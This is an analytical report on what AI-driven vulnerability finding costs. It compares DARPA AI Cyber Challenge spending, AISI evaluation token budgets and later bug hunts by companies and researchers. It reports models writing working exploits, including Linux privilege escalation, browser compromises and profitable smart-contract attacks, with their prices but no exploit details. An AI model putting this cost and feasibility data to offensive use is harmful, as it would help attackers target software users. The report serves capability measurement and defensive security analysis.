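# Inference budgets and cost per vulnerability: engineered bug-finding systems compared with AI cyber evaluations

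## What is being compared, and in which units?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read its data or take it over. Large language models can find such flaws. Engineers build them into systems that search real software for flaws and try to fix them. Evaluators in governments and AI companies give models test tasks to measure how well they can hack, which helps show how dangerous a model might be. Both groups limit how many tokens, steps, hours or dollars a model can use on one target or one attempt. This limit is called the inference budget.

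The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of that competition, reports that each finalist could spend $50,000 on model calls and $85,000 on cloud computers. In the measurement behind *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The competition budget covers 53 software projects over about 143 hours, while AISI's limit covers one attempt at one task. Comparing the two requires converting dollars and tokens to a common unit, which is harder than it looks.

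### From source code to patch

A cyber reasoning system is software that finds vulnerabilities, proves they exist and often patches them, all without human involvement. It combines language models with older tools, especially fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to find one that breaks it.

In the competition, each system received a project's source code and one or more harnesses, small programs that pass an input to the code under test. It first had to find an input that made the code fail. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods for doing this, and five of the seven finalists used both. In the first, many copies of a fuzzer run at once and share the inputs that reach new parts of the code. When the fuzzer gets stuck, language models read the harness, work out which input format it expects, and write Python scripts that generate better starting inputs.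 In the second, model-driven agents read the code, list possible flaws, discard the unlikely ones, and try to write an input that triggers each of the rest. An agent's failed input may be close to one that works, so the fuzzer can try variations of it, and the agents can use the fuzzer's record of which code it has reached to decide where to look.

A proof of vulnerability is an input that reproducibly triggers a flaw. A patching agent uses it to look for the root cause, writes a fix, rebuilds the program, and runs the input again, usually along with the project's own tests. If anything fails, the agent tries again. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. Finally, a system drops duplicates and submits the rest. It spends money at every stage, including on candidates that turn out not to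 be flaws.

### From task to flag

An evaluation run is one attempt by a model-driven agent at one test task. It ends when the agent succeeds or reaches a set limit. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides the usual set-up into a sandboxed target, the information given to the agent, the agent's tools and a grader. The agent works in a loop of steps, also called turns. In each step, the model writes a command, a program executes it in the sandbox, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

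Graders check only the outcome. In Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, the agent must submit a flag, a secret string it can get only by breaking into the target. In CyberGym, which uses real flaws from open-source projects, the agent must produce an input that crashes the unpatched version of a program but not the patched one. That is close to a proof of vulnerability, but CyberGym's main test gives the agent a description of the flaw. The competition bug-finding systems usually had to find flaws unaided, and then had to write patches.

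Cybench's original scaffold stopped after 15 steps and kept only the first prompt and the last three exchanges in memory. Newer scaffolds keep the full history until it nears the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Context compaction then replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compacts at 90% of the window, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compacts at 130,000 tokens. Compaction limits the size of a single prompt but not the total number of tokens used in a run. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) distinguishes the two as peak and cumulative use.

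A budget can also go into more than one attempt. With 50 million tokens for a task, an evaluator can let one attempt run to the end (serial spending) or give ten independent attempts 5 million each (parallel spending). The usual measure for the parallel case is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

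so a task that a model solves one time in twenty has a pass@10 of about 40%. The formula flatters parallel spending when the total is fixed, because *p* may itself fall when each attempt gets a tenth of the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore compare different values of *k* at the same total budget. Outside a test, pass@k also matters only if something can pick out the attempt that worked; for many memory flaws a crash does that. Cyber reasoning systems fit neither pure form, since their agents run side by side but pass inputs to one another.

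### Allowed and spent

A limit is the most a run may spend, and many runs spend much less. Kassianik and colleagues capped each Cybench attempt at $2.10 and counted any attempt that exceeded the cap as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 117 attempts for $42.47, or about 36 cents each, roughly a sixth of the cap. Five of the seven teams in the competition likewise used less than a quarter of their model credits. Comparing one side's limit with the other side's actual spending would therefore be misleading, whichever side the limit came from. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) addresses this by reporting both the limit and the tokens and dollars that runs actually used.

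Cost per success is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. Successes can be counted by attempt or by challenge, and both give a correct figure. For GPT-5.5, the cost is about 39 cents per successful attempt. Kassianik and colleagues ran each challenge three times and divided the same total cost by the number of solved challenges, so they report $1.16 per solved challenge, about three times as much.

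### Why the units do not convert cleanly

The main trouble is that an agent re-reads its history. A model keeps nothing between calls, so at each step the scaffold sends the whole conversation again with the newest output at the end. If every step adds *m* tokens, a run of *T* steps makes the model read

*m* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

tokens in all, the sum that *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses to estimate re-reading in its agents' logs. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens.

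Most of those tokens are cheap. Providers cache the processed form of text that a model has just read and charge about a tenth of the normal input price when the same text is sent again. Output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*). In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) reconstructed 600 published runs of coding agents and found that 98.6% of input tokens could come from the cache. Pricing all input tokens as uncached overstated the bill about sevenfold on average. These figures assume near-ideal caching, which not every provider delivers.

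Researchers also count tokens differently, so their budgets can't be meaningfully ranked by the headline numbers. McFadyen and colleagues count all input, output and reasoning tokens. So does *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives each agent a target budget of 100 million tokens and counts cached input in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a budget of 5 million, but counts a cached token as a tenth of a token and an output token as two. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* starts with a budget of 393,216 tokens per agent run and counts only the tokens the model writes.

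Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Bai and colleagues gave eight models the same 500 programming tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A token cap therefore restricts some models more than others, and a dollar cap restricts expensive models more. As the price per token falls, a fixed dollar budget also pays for a longer run each year. Steps are an even less precise unit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per run, and the average cost of a run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

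The number of hours a run takes depends on how fast the provider serves the model, how long the model's commands take to execute and how many agents work at once. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their runs had used when the time limits of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, would have cut them off. The 10-minute limit corresponded to roughly 0.9 million tokens and the 3.3-hour limit to roughly 7.3 million, so twenty times the time meant only about eight times the tokens.

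Fuzzing uses no tokens, so it is measured in processor hours, each of which is one processor core working for one hour. Zhang and colleagues used 8,906 processor hours to test plain fuzzing on the competition's flaws, with 16 cores per harness for up to six hours at a time. At an assumed five cents per processor hour, that is about $445, which a token limit would not include. Evaluators usually leave out processor costs, and Kassianik and colleagues price the agent's command line at zero.

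### One step limit, converted

In this example, an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt containing its instructions, tool descriptions and task. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 500 back from its tools, and the scaffold keeps all of it. The figure for tool output is a realistic average, since in Kumar and Pandey's sample, reading files and running commands returned 294 tokens on average, and editing returned 787. The prices are those that *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Sonnet, per million tokens: $3 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. The example assumes perfect caching, no charge for storing text in the cache and no compaction.

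With a limit of 100 steps, the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and the last is 109,000. Over the whole run, the model reads 5.95 million tokens and writes 50,000. Of the input tokens, 109,000 are new and cost $0.33, while the other 5.84 million come from the cache and cost $1.75. The output costs $0.75, which brings the total to $2.83.

| Steps | Tokens, all counted | Cost with caching | Cost with all input at the fresh price |
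|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 million | $1.05 | $5.55 |
| 61 | 2.47 million | $1.38 | $7.78 |
| 100 | 6.0 million | $2.83 | $18.60 |
| 200 | 22 million | $8.63 | $67.20 |

A limit of 2.5 million tokens would stop this agent during its 62nd step, after it had spent about $1.40. Whether a run reaches the limit also depends on how tokens are counted. The 100-step run uses 6 million tokens if every token counts, about 0.8 million under the weights in *Agent in a Bottle*, and 50,000 if only output tokens count.

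This example is a rough estimate. By step 200 the prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, which is more than some models can take in, so a real run would have compacted its context by then and read fewer tokens. Real steps also vary in size. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, McFadyen and colleagues measured about 473,000 tokens with a limit of 50 steps and 16 million with a limit of 250. The assumptions here would give 1.75 million and 34 million, which are two to four times too high. The conversion can therefore distinguish a cost of $1 from $100, but not from $3.

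### Unable, or stopped too early?

For a given run, let κ be the number of tokens at which it would first succeed if nobody stopped it, with κ infinite if it never would. An evaluator who stops the run at a budget *B* sees a success only if κ is at most *B*. The score at *B* is the share of runs that succeed within *B* tokens, and the capability curve plots that score against *B*. A benchmark result at one fixed budget is a single point on the curve. A run may fail because the model cannot do the task with that scaffold, or because κ is finite but above *B*. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes this risk that a failed run lacked budget rather than ability.

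AISI uses results from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

A model can run out of tokens on a task it would have failed anyway. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made little difference. The model may have been repeating steps without making progress, or the increase may have been too small to have a visible effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require a run with a much larger budget.

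The narrow question is how the score changes when only the budget *B* rises and the model, scaffold and task stay fixed. It is harder to tell whether budget explains the success of the engineered systems, because they also have fuzzers, specialised agents and different targets, none of which a bigger budget would give an evaluation agent.

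## What did the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spend, and what did it buy?

Seven cyber reasoning systems ran for about 143 hours in the scored round of the final, which opened on 26 June 2025. DARPA announced the results that August. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the teams lost access to their cloud accounts as the round began, so no team could restart a crashed system or change a bad setting. On the internet, the systems could reach only the competition's server, the approved commercial models and the files needed to build the software under test.

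Each challenge was a copy of a real open-source C or Java project, in which the organisers had usually planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges, five of which came without harnesses and earned no points. Of the other 48, 16 were full scans, which gave a system 12 hours to search a whole codebase, and 32 were delta scans, which gave it six hours to find the flaws that a given set of code changes had introduced. Eight of the 48 contained no planted flaws. Other accounts give different totals, as high as the 60 tasks that lkmidas (2025) reports.

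DARPA released the challenges in seven batches to limit how many a system had to handle at once. *ATLANTIS*, a report on the winning system by Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), gives that limit as eight. The $85,000 for cloud computers and $50,000 for model calls covered the whole round, and each team decided how to divide the money among challenges. DARPA charged model calls at the providers' list prices and ignored anything a system submitted after either budget ran out. Teams had separate development funds of $100,000 in cloud credit, plus $50,000 in model credit from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

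### What earned points

A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A system could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a bug report from the organisers was correct, and up to 7 for a bundle, which links a proof, a patch and a report about the same flaw. A wrong bundle cost as many points as a right one would have earned. Proofs, patches and verdicts on reports lost value steadily until they were worth half at the deadline:

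points = full value × (0.5 + time left / (2 × length of window)).

DARPA then multiplied a system's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. A system therefore lost little for occasional errors but more for guessing. The loss was about 0.01% of its points at *r* = 0.9, 6% at 0.5, and 13% at 0.4.

The treatment of duplicates affects most of the cost figures from the competition. A second proof of the same flaw earned no extra points and did not affect the accuracy factor, but DARPA scored only the last proof submitted for each flaw, which was worth less because it came later. A second patch for the same flaw lowered the accuracy factor. All seven teams therefore submitted proofs as soon as they had them but were more careful with patches. Four of them first worked out the smallest set of patches that would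 cover all their known proofs.

The average proof arrived a quarter of the way through its window, which is three hours into a full scan or an hour and a half into a delta scan. Because the scoring rewarded early results and the window closed after 12 hours at most, the final gives little evidence of what these systems would find on a second day with the same target.

### How many flaws there were

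DARPA's first totals don't match the later ones. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney reported 70 planted flaws, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43, and 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws and 25 real ones.

DARPA corrected the total from 70 to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). It did not change the counts of 54 found and 43 patched, so the share found rose from 77% to 86%. The old total still appears elsewhere, including in the results table that Kim and colleagues published in September 2025.

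Neither source explains why Carney counts 18 real flaws and Zhang and colleagues count 25. Carney lists six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues, who worked later and had the organisers' full database, list ten in C and 15 in Java. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security that advised the organisers, reports 27 candidate flaws, all of which engineers reproduced. Its list of affected projects leaves out PDFBox and POI, two Java libraries where Zhang and colleagues place 13 of their 25, so the 27 cannot be the same 25 plus two more. The sources probably differ in which crashes they count as separate flaws. The best available total is 79 distinct flaws that at least one system found, of which 54 were planted and 25 were real.

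### What each team spent

Zhang and colleagues report how many of each team's submissions counted towards its accuracy and what percentage of those were correct. Multiplying the two gives the numbers of accepted proofs and patches in this table. Several teams may have proved the same flaw, so the 203 accepted proofs cover far fewer than 203 flaws.

| Team (system) | Cloud | Models | Score | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches |
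|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | $73,900 | $29,400 | 392.8 | 43 | 31 |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | $18,500 | $21,100 | 219.4 | 28 | 19 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | $20,300 | $11,500 | 210.7 | 34 | 20 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | $63,200 | $12,200 | 153.7 | 28 | 14 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | $54,900 | $2,900 | 135.9 | 28 | 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | $38,700 | $1,100 | 105.0 | 41 | 3 |
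| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | $7,100 | $600 | 9.6 | 1 | 1 |
| All seven | $276,600 | $78,800 | 1,227.1 | 203 | 99 |

None of the seven teams ran out of money. Together they spent about $355,000 of the $945,000 available, or 38%. Team Atlanta had made it a design goal to use all of its credit, but left 41% of its model credit and 13% of its cloud credit unspent.

Trail of Bits and Theori left money unspent partly because their systems crashed. The logs contain no activity from Trail of Bits after the third of the seven batches, or from Theori after the fourth. Team Atlanta's system ran through all seven batches and built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped, although it failed on every challenge based on POI.

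In the first practice round, Trail of Bits' system found and patched a flaw in each of the two challenges for about $1,000 of an available $30,000, according to the company's *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025). In the second practice round, the system failed after three challenges because of a filename-length problem that a larger budget would not have fixed.

Total spending is a poor guide to results. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, Shellphish $57,800 and FuzzingBrain $75,400, and each ended with 28 accepted proofs. Model spending seems to be a better guide. Ranking the teams by it gives the same order as the final standings, except that Theori and FuzzingBrain swap places. Kim and colleagues see clear correlations between investment and performance in these figures.

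The finalists' results can't show how much spending on model calls raised their scores. A system that finds a flaw then spends more on model calls to patch it, and patches were worth three times as much as proofs, so success leads to spending as well as resulting from it. A system that crashes stops both spending and scoring. Seven teams are too few to separate these effects, especially since their systems differed in almost every other respect.

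42-b3yond-6ug is the clearest exception. It spent $1,100 on models and had 41 accepted proofs, only two fewer than Team Atlanta. Its system relied on fuzzing and used models mainly for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. This approach worked well partly because plain fuzzing can find about half of the planted flaws. The team came sixth because a bug in its patch submission system left it with only three accepted patches.

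### What a result cost

The next table divides each team's spending by its results. The cost per challenge assumes 53 challenges. It understates what Trail of Bits and Theori spent per challenge they worked on, because neither system was active for the whole round.

| Team | Total cost per accepted proof | Model cost per accepted proof | Total cost per point | Total cost per challenge | Logged tokens per challenge |
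|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $2,400 | $680 | $260 | $1,950 | 89 million |
| Trail of Bits | $1,410 | $750 | $180 | $750 | 126 million |
| Theori | $940 | $340 | $150 | $600 | 17 million |
| FuzzingBrain | $2,690 | $440 | $490 | $1,420 | 9.5 million |
| Shellphish | $2,060 | $100 | $430 | $1,090 | 46 million |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $970 | $27 | $380 | $750 | 2.4 million |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | $810 | $150 | 2.9 million |

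Trail of Bits (2025) published each team's cost per point soon after the results and got the same figures for every team except Lacrosse. It calculated $751 per point for Lacrosse, using a total that is smaller than the sum of its own cloud and model figures.

The total cost per proof overstates the cost of finding a flaw because it includes everything a system did, including patching. The model cost per proof understates it because it leaves out the processors that did much of the finding. For 42-b3yond-6ug the two figures are $970 and $27, so measuring only model spending, as most evaluations do, would miss 97% of that team's total cost per proof.

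Team Atlanta won, but Theori had the lowest cost per accepted proof, per point and per accepted patch. Theori paid about $1,590 per accepted patch, while Team Atlanta paid about $3,330. Systems presumably find the cheapest flaws first and pay more for each additional one, so Team Atlanta's higher average doesn't necessarily mean it was less efficient. The competition rewarded results rather than thrift, and first prize was $4 million, so spending another $60,000 to gain points was an easy decision.

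Theori also lost 16.3 points to inaccuracy, more than any other team. It was ahead of Trail of Bits before the accuracy factor was applied, but finished 8.7 points behind. Only 20 of its 63 counted patches were correct. Cost per point therefore depends partly on how cautiously a team submitted, and would change under different scoring rules even if the system did the same work.

### The $152 figure

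DARPA's own cost figure, an average of about $152 per competition task, is far lower than any of these. In the agency's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), office director Kathleen Fisher described it as $152 per successful task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported it as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability.

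When Carney announced the results, he defined a task success as a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle. One flaw could therefore produce four successes for one team, and more if several teams found it, which rules out the magazine's reading.

The definition doesn't fully explain the $152 figure, though. Carney gave total spending as $359,000, and dividing that by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. The accepted results in Zhang and colleagues' tables add up to 431 successes (203 proofs, 99 patches, 38 correct verdicts and 91 correct bundles), at an average cost of about $830.

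The most likely explanation is that DARPA counted duplicate proofs as successes. This is an inference, since Carney did not say how many successes there were. There were certainly enough duplicates, because the teams submitted 2,519 proofs and only 241 counted towards accuracy. If 85% of all submitted proofs reproduced a crash, there would be about 2,360 successes.

Lacrosse generated more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before its system ran out of resources and crashed. If it submitted them all, about half of the successes behind the $152 figure could be one team's repeated proofs of that flaw. Team Atlanta filtered its proofs carefully, but Kim and colleagues still count 118 that passed verification, nearly three times its 43 accepted proofs.

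DARPA may instead have divided only the money spent on models, which Carney put at $82,000. That would imply about 540 successes, which is closer to 431 but still too high, and the descriptions of the figure do not mention leaving out cloud costs. The published numbers are not enough to determine how DARPA calculated the figure.

Under either explanation, $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw, let alone finding and fixing one. Theori spent about ten times that per accepted patch. Together, the seven teams spent about $4,500 for each of the 79 distinct flaws they found. That figure is high partly because the systems worked separately and often found the same flaws.

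### Tokens

The organisers collected logs of model use from every system. Zhang and colleagues warn that these logs are incomplete, so totals from them are lower bounds. FuzzingBrain's logs, for example, cover only two models, although the team paid three providers.

Team Atlanta's logs contain about 4.7 billion tokens, or roughly 89 million per challenge. At the low end, 42-b3yond-6ug logged 2.4 million per challenge, about as many as AISI allows for one attempt at one task. Both teams had the same budget, but Team Atlanta's system used more than 30 times as many tokens per challenge.

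The two published sets of token totals agree for Team Atlanta but differ for Trail of Bits and Shellphish. Kim and colleagues report 13.2 billion tokens for Trail of Bits and 4.9 billion for Shellphish, while the model-by-model figures in Zhang and colleagues add up to 6.7 billion and 2.4 billion. Kim and colleagues may have counted the same log entries twice, since their totals are almost exactly double the others, but neither paper discusses this. The table above uses the smaller totals.

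Even on the smaller count, Trail of Bits used about 40% more tokens than Team Atlanta and paid 28% less for them. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower cost to cheaper models. They also note that their own system asked for longer outputs, such as lists of possible flaws and programs that generate inputs. Output tokens, which are more expensive, made up about 14% of Team Atlanta's total, compared with a share that can be below 1% in a long agent run.

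Such a system uses tokens differently from a typical evaluation agent. Team Atlanta made 696,500 model calls, or about 13,000 per challenge, with an average of 6,800 tokens each. An agent that keeps its whole history for 100 steps might read 60,000 tokens in an average call. Most of Team Atlanta's budget evidently went to short exchanges, and much less to long conversations.

Teams were also constrained by how many tokens per minute the model providers let them use. Anthropic's standard limits were too low for eight challenges at once, so the organisers negotiated limits more than four times higher. For Claude Sonnet 4, that came to 1.775 million tokens per minute. Team Atlanta then set a lower limit for each part of its system so that no single part could use up the whole allowance.

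### How much ran at once

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, but they divided the work among models in different ways. Team Atlanta had its eight patching agents, while FuzzingBrain had 23 strategies, each in its own script: 12 for full scans, eight for delta scans, and three for other tasks. BugBuster used one patching agent with 16 combinations of prompt contents and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Artiphishell consisted of 53 components, which a central program started as needed.

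These numbers describe how the teams designed their systems. They can't be used to rank the systems by how much ran at the same time, because a component may be a small program that makes no model calls, while a single strategy can run in hundreds of copies. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* gives estimates of scale, based on interviews with the teams before the results came out. Lacrosse ran 300 to 500 fuzzing agents, similar to Trail of Bits' own number. FuzzingBrain ran thousands of model-driven agents at once, and its team hoped that scale and a mix of models would make up for the unreliability of each agent. These estimates are less certain than the logs because they are one competitor's account of the others.

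A crash shows which of many parallel attempts at a proof of vulnerability worked. Patches are harder to judge because a patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests without fixing the underlying flaw. FuzzingBrain and Theori had the least accurate patches, with 23% and 32% correct. Zhang and colleagues trace the low accuracy to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, and suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates.

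Shellphish, at the other extreme, collected all candidate patches, waited at least an hour before submitting, and ran a fuzzer against each patched program for five minutes to see whether it still broke. All 11 of its counted patches were correct, but that is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues think the mix of challenges it patched may also have helped. They also conclude that the team's system was too complicated and missed flaws that simpler methods could find.

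### How Team Atlanta divided its budget

Team Atlanta's report describes its budgeting in the most detail. The team set aside 20% of its cloud budget for running costs such as storage, networking and monitoring, which left $68,000 for the challenges. It planned for about 1,500 processor cores on each full scan and 3,000 on each delta scan. Since a delta scan lasted half as long, both came to 18,000 core-hours, or about $1,280 per challenge. With equal budgets, a system spends as much on a library of 16,000 lines as on one of several million, unless something adjusts the plan.

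Atlantis adjusted its budget for each challenge to some extent. When a challenge arrived, a manager program divided the remaining money by the number of challenges still to come. It reserved a fixed set of machines for itself and for patching, including five 32-core machines for the patching agents. It divided the rest between two bug-finding modules, one built for the challenge's language and one that worked on both languages. The manager could start more machines for projects with more harnesses. Anything a challenge did not use went back into the pool for later ones.

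The manager divided model credit in the same way. It kept $500 for judging bug reports over the whole competition, then gave 37.5% of each challenge's share to each of the two bug-finding modules and 25% to patching. Spread evenly over 53 challenges, the remaining credit comes to about $930 each: $350 for each bug-finding module and $230 for patching. Each module had its own access key with a spending limit, so it could not spend another module's share.

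The manager also requested at most ten patches for each combination of fuzzer and crash detector. It gave the patching agents 30 minutes per flaw, because dozens of flaws could be waiting at once. On one challenge based on Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code, building the program took up most of the 30 minutes, and the agents ran out of time without producing a patch. Zhang and colleagues later ran one of the same agents on that flaw alone, with a working proof supplied, and it wrote a correct patch.

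## What do commercial tools and later bug hunts report spending?

DARPA gave all seven finalists the same targets, budgets and price list, but later bug hunts have no common rules. Companies, AI laboratories and independent researchers choose their own targets and decide which costs to publish. Some of the best-known figures cover only the successful run.

### One V8 flaw at three prices

Theori, which came third in the competition, now sells its technology as Xint. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested whether seven publicly available models could find a real, critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaw was absent from the models' training data, so they could not recall it. At first, even the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for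 $4.24.

Xint's summary dates the failure to eight months before the cheapest success, but its main text dates it to May, four months before. These may be two different attempts, or one of the dates may be wrong. The cost therefore fell from $350 without a result to $4.24 with one in four to eight months.

Xint gives one price for each date and does not say how many runs it made, so luck could account for some of the fall. If a model has a constant chance of success per dollar spent, two successful runs by equally able models would differ in cost by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time, so the drop from $43 to $4.24 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The earlier failure is stronger evidence, because under the same assumption the probability that one run fails at $350 and an equally able model succeeds by $4.24 is below 0.5%. Picking the best of seven models raises both probabilities,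 but the models very likely did improve.

These prices are for off-the-shelf models, and Xint's own product may spend more or less. Leano (2026), in *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough*, says that Xint's customers know their costs in advance, while AI laboratories charge by the token. A fixed price protects the customer from a large bill but doesn't show how much the system spends on each target. Xint is more open about time. Its blog reports that it found a flaw in a driver on Google's Pixel phones in three hours, without source code (Xint dates this to September 2026). Theori reports that a critical flaw in the programming language Python took under 45 minutes of human work to find, assess and fix.

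### Anthropic's campaigns

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used the model to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. The company ran the same simple agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

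The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. Charging the whole $20,000 to one flaw would overstate its cost, since the same money paid for the other findings. If there were about 40 findings, they cost at most $500 each on average.

The cost of finding that flaw again depends on why the other runs missed it. Anthropic told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so most of them were working on other files. If an agent pointed at the right file nearly always finds the flaw, an attacker who suspected that file would pay about $50. If such agents usually miss it, another thousand runs might not find it. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many runs covered the file.

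They also ran the agent several hundred times on FFmpeg, a video library used by a great many programs, for roughly $10,000. The agent found several important flaws, including one that has existed in its present form since 2010, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by April. Each run probably cost $20 to $35, a little more than the OpenBSD average.

Turning a flaw into an exploit, a program that uses it to do what an attacker wants, costs more per attempt. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Anthropic describes two of the exploits in detail, both of which give an ordinary user full control of the machine. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took under a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic chose these two because they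 best showed the model's abilities, so they may have cost more than a typical success. Neither figure includes any of the cost of failed attempts.

A month earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a two-week search of the Firefox browser with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The model found the first vulnerability in 20 minutes.

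Ben Asher and colleagues don't report what the search cost, only the cost of a follow-up in which the model tried to exploit the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. The team estimates that finding a flaw costs about a tenth as much as exploiting one. That ratio would imply about $200 per vulnerability and $4,400 for all 22, but these are rough inferences from an approximate ratio.

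Anthropic also published the full cost of a search that found very little. Researchers in its fellowship programme ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. Its exploits took $3,694 in a simulation, so an attacker would have profited by about $218.

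### Independent researchers and other companies

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write an exploit for QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, with many protections turned on. One agent succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, costing about $50. Because four agents were working on the problem at once, Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150.

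Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a hunt in which a person guided the model. A Hacktron researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord, starting from flaws that Google had already fixed. The work took a week and 22 sessions, used 2.33 billion tokens and cost $2,283. The researcher spent about 20 hours on it, mostly noticing when the model was stuck and redirecting it.

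Automation can be far cheaper when the goal is narrower. Exploit Intel reported an automated run that started from a known V8 flaw, CVE-2026-3910, and built an input that triggers it. The run took about 75 minutes and 630 turns and cost $14.38. Hacktron's researcher had tried the same flaw and given up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether a model could attack Firefox during the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published in a project's source code and when it reaches users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model had up to 48 hours per version and compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

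Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. The six successful attacks cost about $1,000 each in computing, together about 6% of the total. An attacker who could reuse the set-up would pay about $1,000 for an attack, but having to build it might bring the cost closer to the full sum. Ament and colleagues then spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none worked.

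The security start-up depthfirst reports the lowest cost for a large batch of new flaws. According to Creative Collaboration's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* (2026), depthfirst's agent found 21 previously unknown flaws for roughly $1,000 in computing, or about $48 each. The total is a tenth of what Anthropic spent on FFmpeg two months earlier. However, the two hunts may have found flaws of very different severity, and depthfirst has a commercial interest in the result.

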